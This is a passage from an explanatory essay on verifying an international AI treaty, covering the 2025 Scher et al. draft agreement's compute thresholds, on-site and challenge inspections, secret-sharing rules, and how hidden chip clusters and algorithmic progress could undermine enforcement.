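Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip mechanisms able to withstand a state's covert attacks. In November 2025, more than a year after that estimate, they knew of no significant progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* put on-chip metering in the same category as cryptographic proofs.

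Methods that rely on people would be ready much sooner. Inspectors can interview employees, and a treaty can protect whistleblowers who report violations. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini, so a secret project of that size would have to keep many people quiet. Inspectors can limit an interview to whether the company broke a rule, which protects the company's methods. But nobody knows how well interviews and whistleblowing would work against a government that chose a small, loyal team, and such teams will get smaller as AI takes over more of the research.

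### The 2025 draft agreement

Scher and colleagues combine most of these methods in their draft. For ways to monitor chips, they cite Baker and colleagues as well as *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues.

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². A company planning a run between these limits would have to report its code and data to a new Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. They could examine the code and data there but could not remove any data or storage devices.

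One clause of the draft directs the technical body to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets. But the same article says that the body "does not filter or withhold information from the U.S. and PRC." An American company's secrets would therefore be protected from most of the world but not from the Chinese government, which the company probably fears most. The draft bars governments from obtaining models they did not train unless the owner agrees, but it does not explicitly give training code the same protection.

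Scher and colleagues included the sharing rule because they believe neither power would rely on anyone else's analysis. They accept leaks as a drawback of the agreement. Leaks might do less harm under the draft than they would today, because it allows only approved training methods in monitored runs and bans research into better ones. They would be much harder to accept under a treaty that let companies keep competing to build the most advanced AI.

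The draft also allows challenge inspections. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, compared with up to 108 hours after notice in Tóth's text. Until the site opened, officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accused country and its accuser would have to approve the inspectors, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year.

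However, an Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under Tóth's text, 26 of 51 governments could have approved a facility investigation over the accused state's objections. The draft AI treaty relies instead on each side's intelligence agencies and the threat of sanctions or even military action.

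If the technical body could not verify what a cluster was doing, the draft would require its owner to turn it off. Inspectors can confirm that a machine is off without learning anything about its work. A company could therefore protect a valuable secret by shutting down the cluster, though it would lose the use of its chips.

### How many sites inspectors would have to watch

Mahley thought that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of sites relevant to the biological convention. A treaty that covered only the largest AI training runs would have far fewer sites to monitor. The 58-day run in the earlier example would need about 100,000 H100s, which at up to 700 watts each would draw up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, enough for at most 20 sites of this size.

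Leaving a data center with 100,000 chips off a declaration would also be much more suspicious than leaving out a brewery or a biological laboratory, because a government that had agreed to list its AI data centers could not plausibly claim to have overlooked one that large.

But this advantage depends on how low the treaty sets its limit. The same two million chips, divided into groups of 16, would make 125,000 groups, more than the number of sites Mahley considered hopeless. The table combines Scher and colleagues' view of how hard it would be to find hidden clusters with the time each cluster would need for two training runs. It uses their assumptions about chip speed and leaves out the losses when many chips work together.

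| Hidden H100s | How hard to find | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 58 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 16 years |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 4 months | 160 years |
| 16 | Exempt from monitoring | 2 years | 1,000 years |

A ban on runs of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would be fairly safe from hidden clusters, because any cluster fast enough to break it within a year or two would be easy to find. A ban at 10²⁴ would not be, because a thousand chips could break it in less than two weeks and inspectors might never find them.

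Nuclear inspections suggest that this risk is real. According to Baker, the early inspection system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Governments strengthened it after Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections.

Scher and colleagues would reduce the number of sites by moving small clusters into larger, monitored data centers, where their owners could keep using them remotely. A biological treaty could not have consolidated hospitals, breweries and university laboratories in this way. The move would inconvenience AI companies somewhat, but many of them already rent chips in other companies' buildings.

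### What could erode the advantage

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in less than six years. A violator could then use a cluster that inspectors might not find. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold on its own.

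To keep the number of sites small, Scher and colleagues would ban research into better algorithms and more efficient chips. But enforcing that ban would require interviewing researchers and placing auditors inside organizations, which would make inspections more intrusive.

Baker and colleagues have a more modest aim because they doubt that any system could prevent violations indefinitely as chips and algorithms improve. Verification could instead focus on the most advanced models, so that governments understood new dangers and could prepare defenses before many others could build similar models. Inspectors would then need to monitor only the largest data centers, but the treaty would no longer stop older capabilities from spreading.

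Developers are also getting better at spreading training over many small clusters, none of which would stand out in a satellite image. Tracking chips from the factory would still help, and so would whistleblowers, since people have to buy and connect the chips.

Inspections of training can't control open-weight models once their developers have published the weights for anyone to download. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and had released many of them openly, and no treaty could recall the copies. Scher and colleagues would instead ban anyone from training an existing model further with more than 10²³ operations. Sixteen H100 chips, the most their proposal would let an owner keep unmonitored, would reach that limit in about 73 days.
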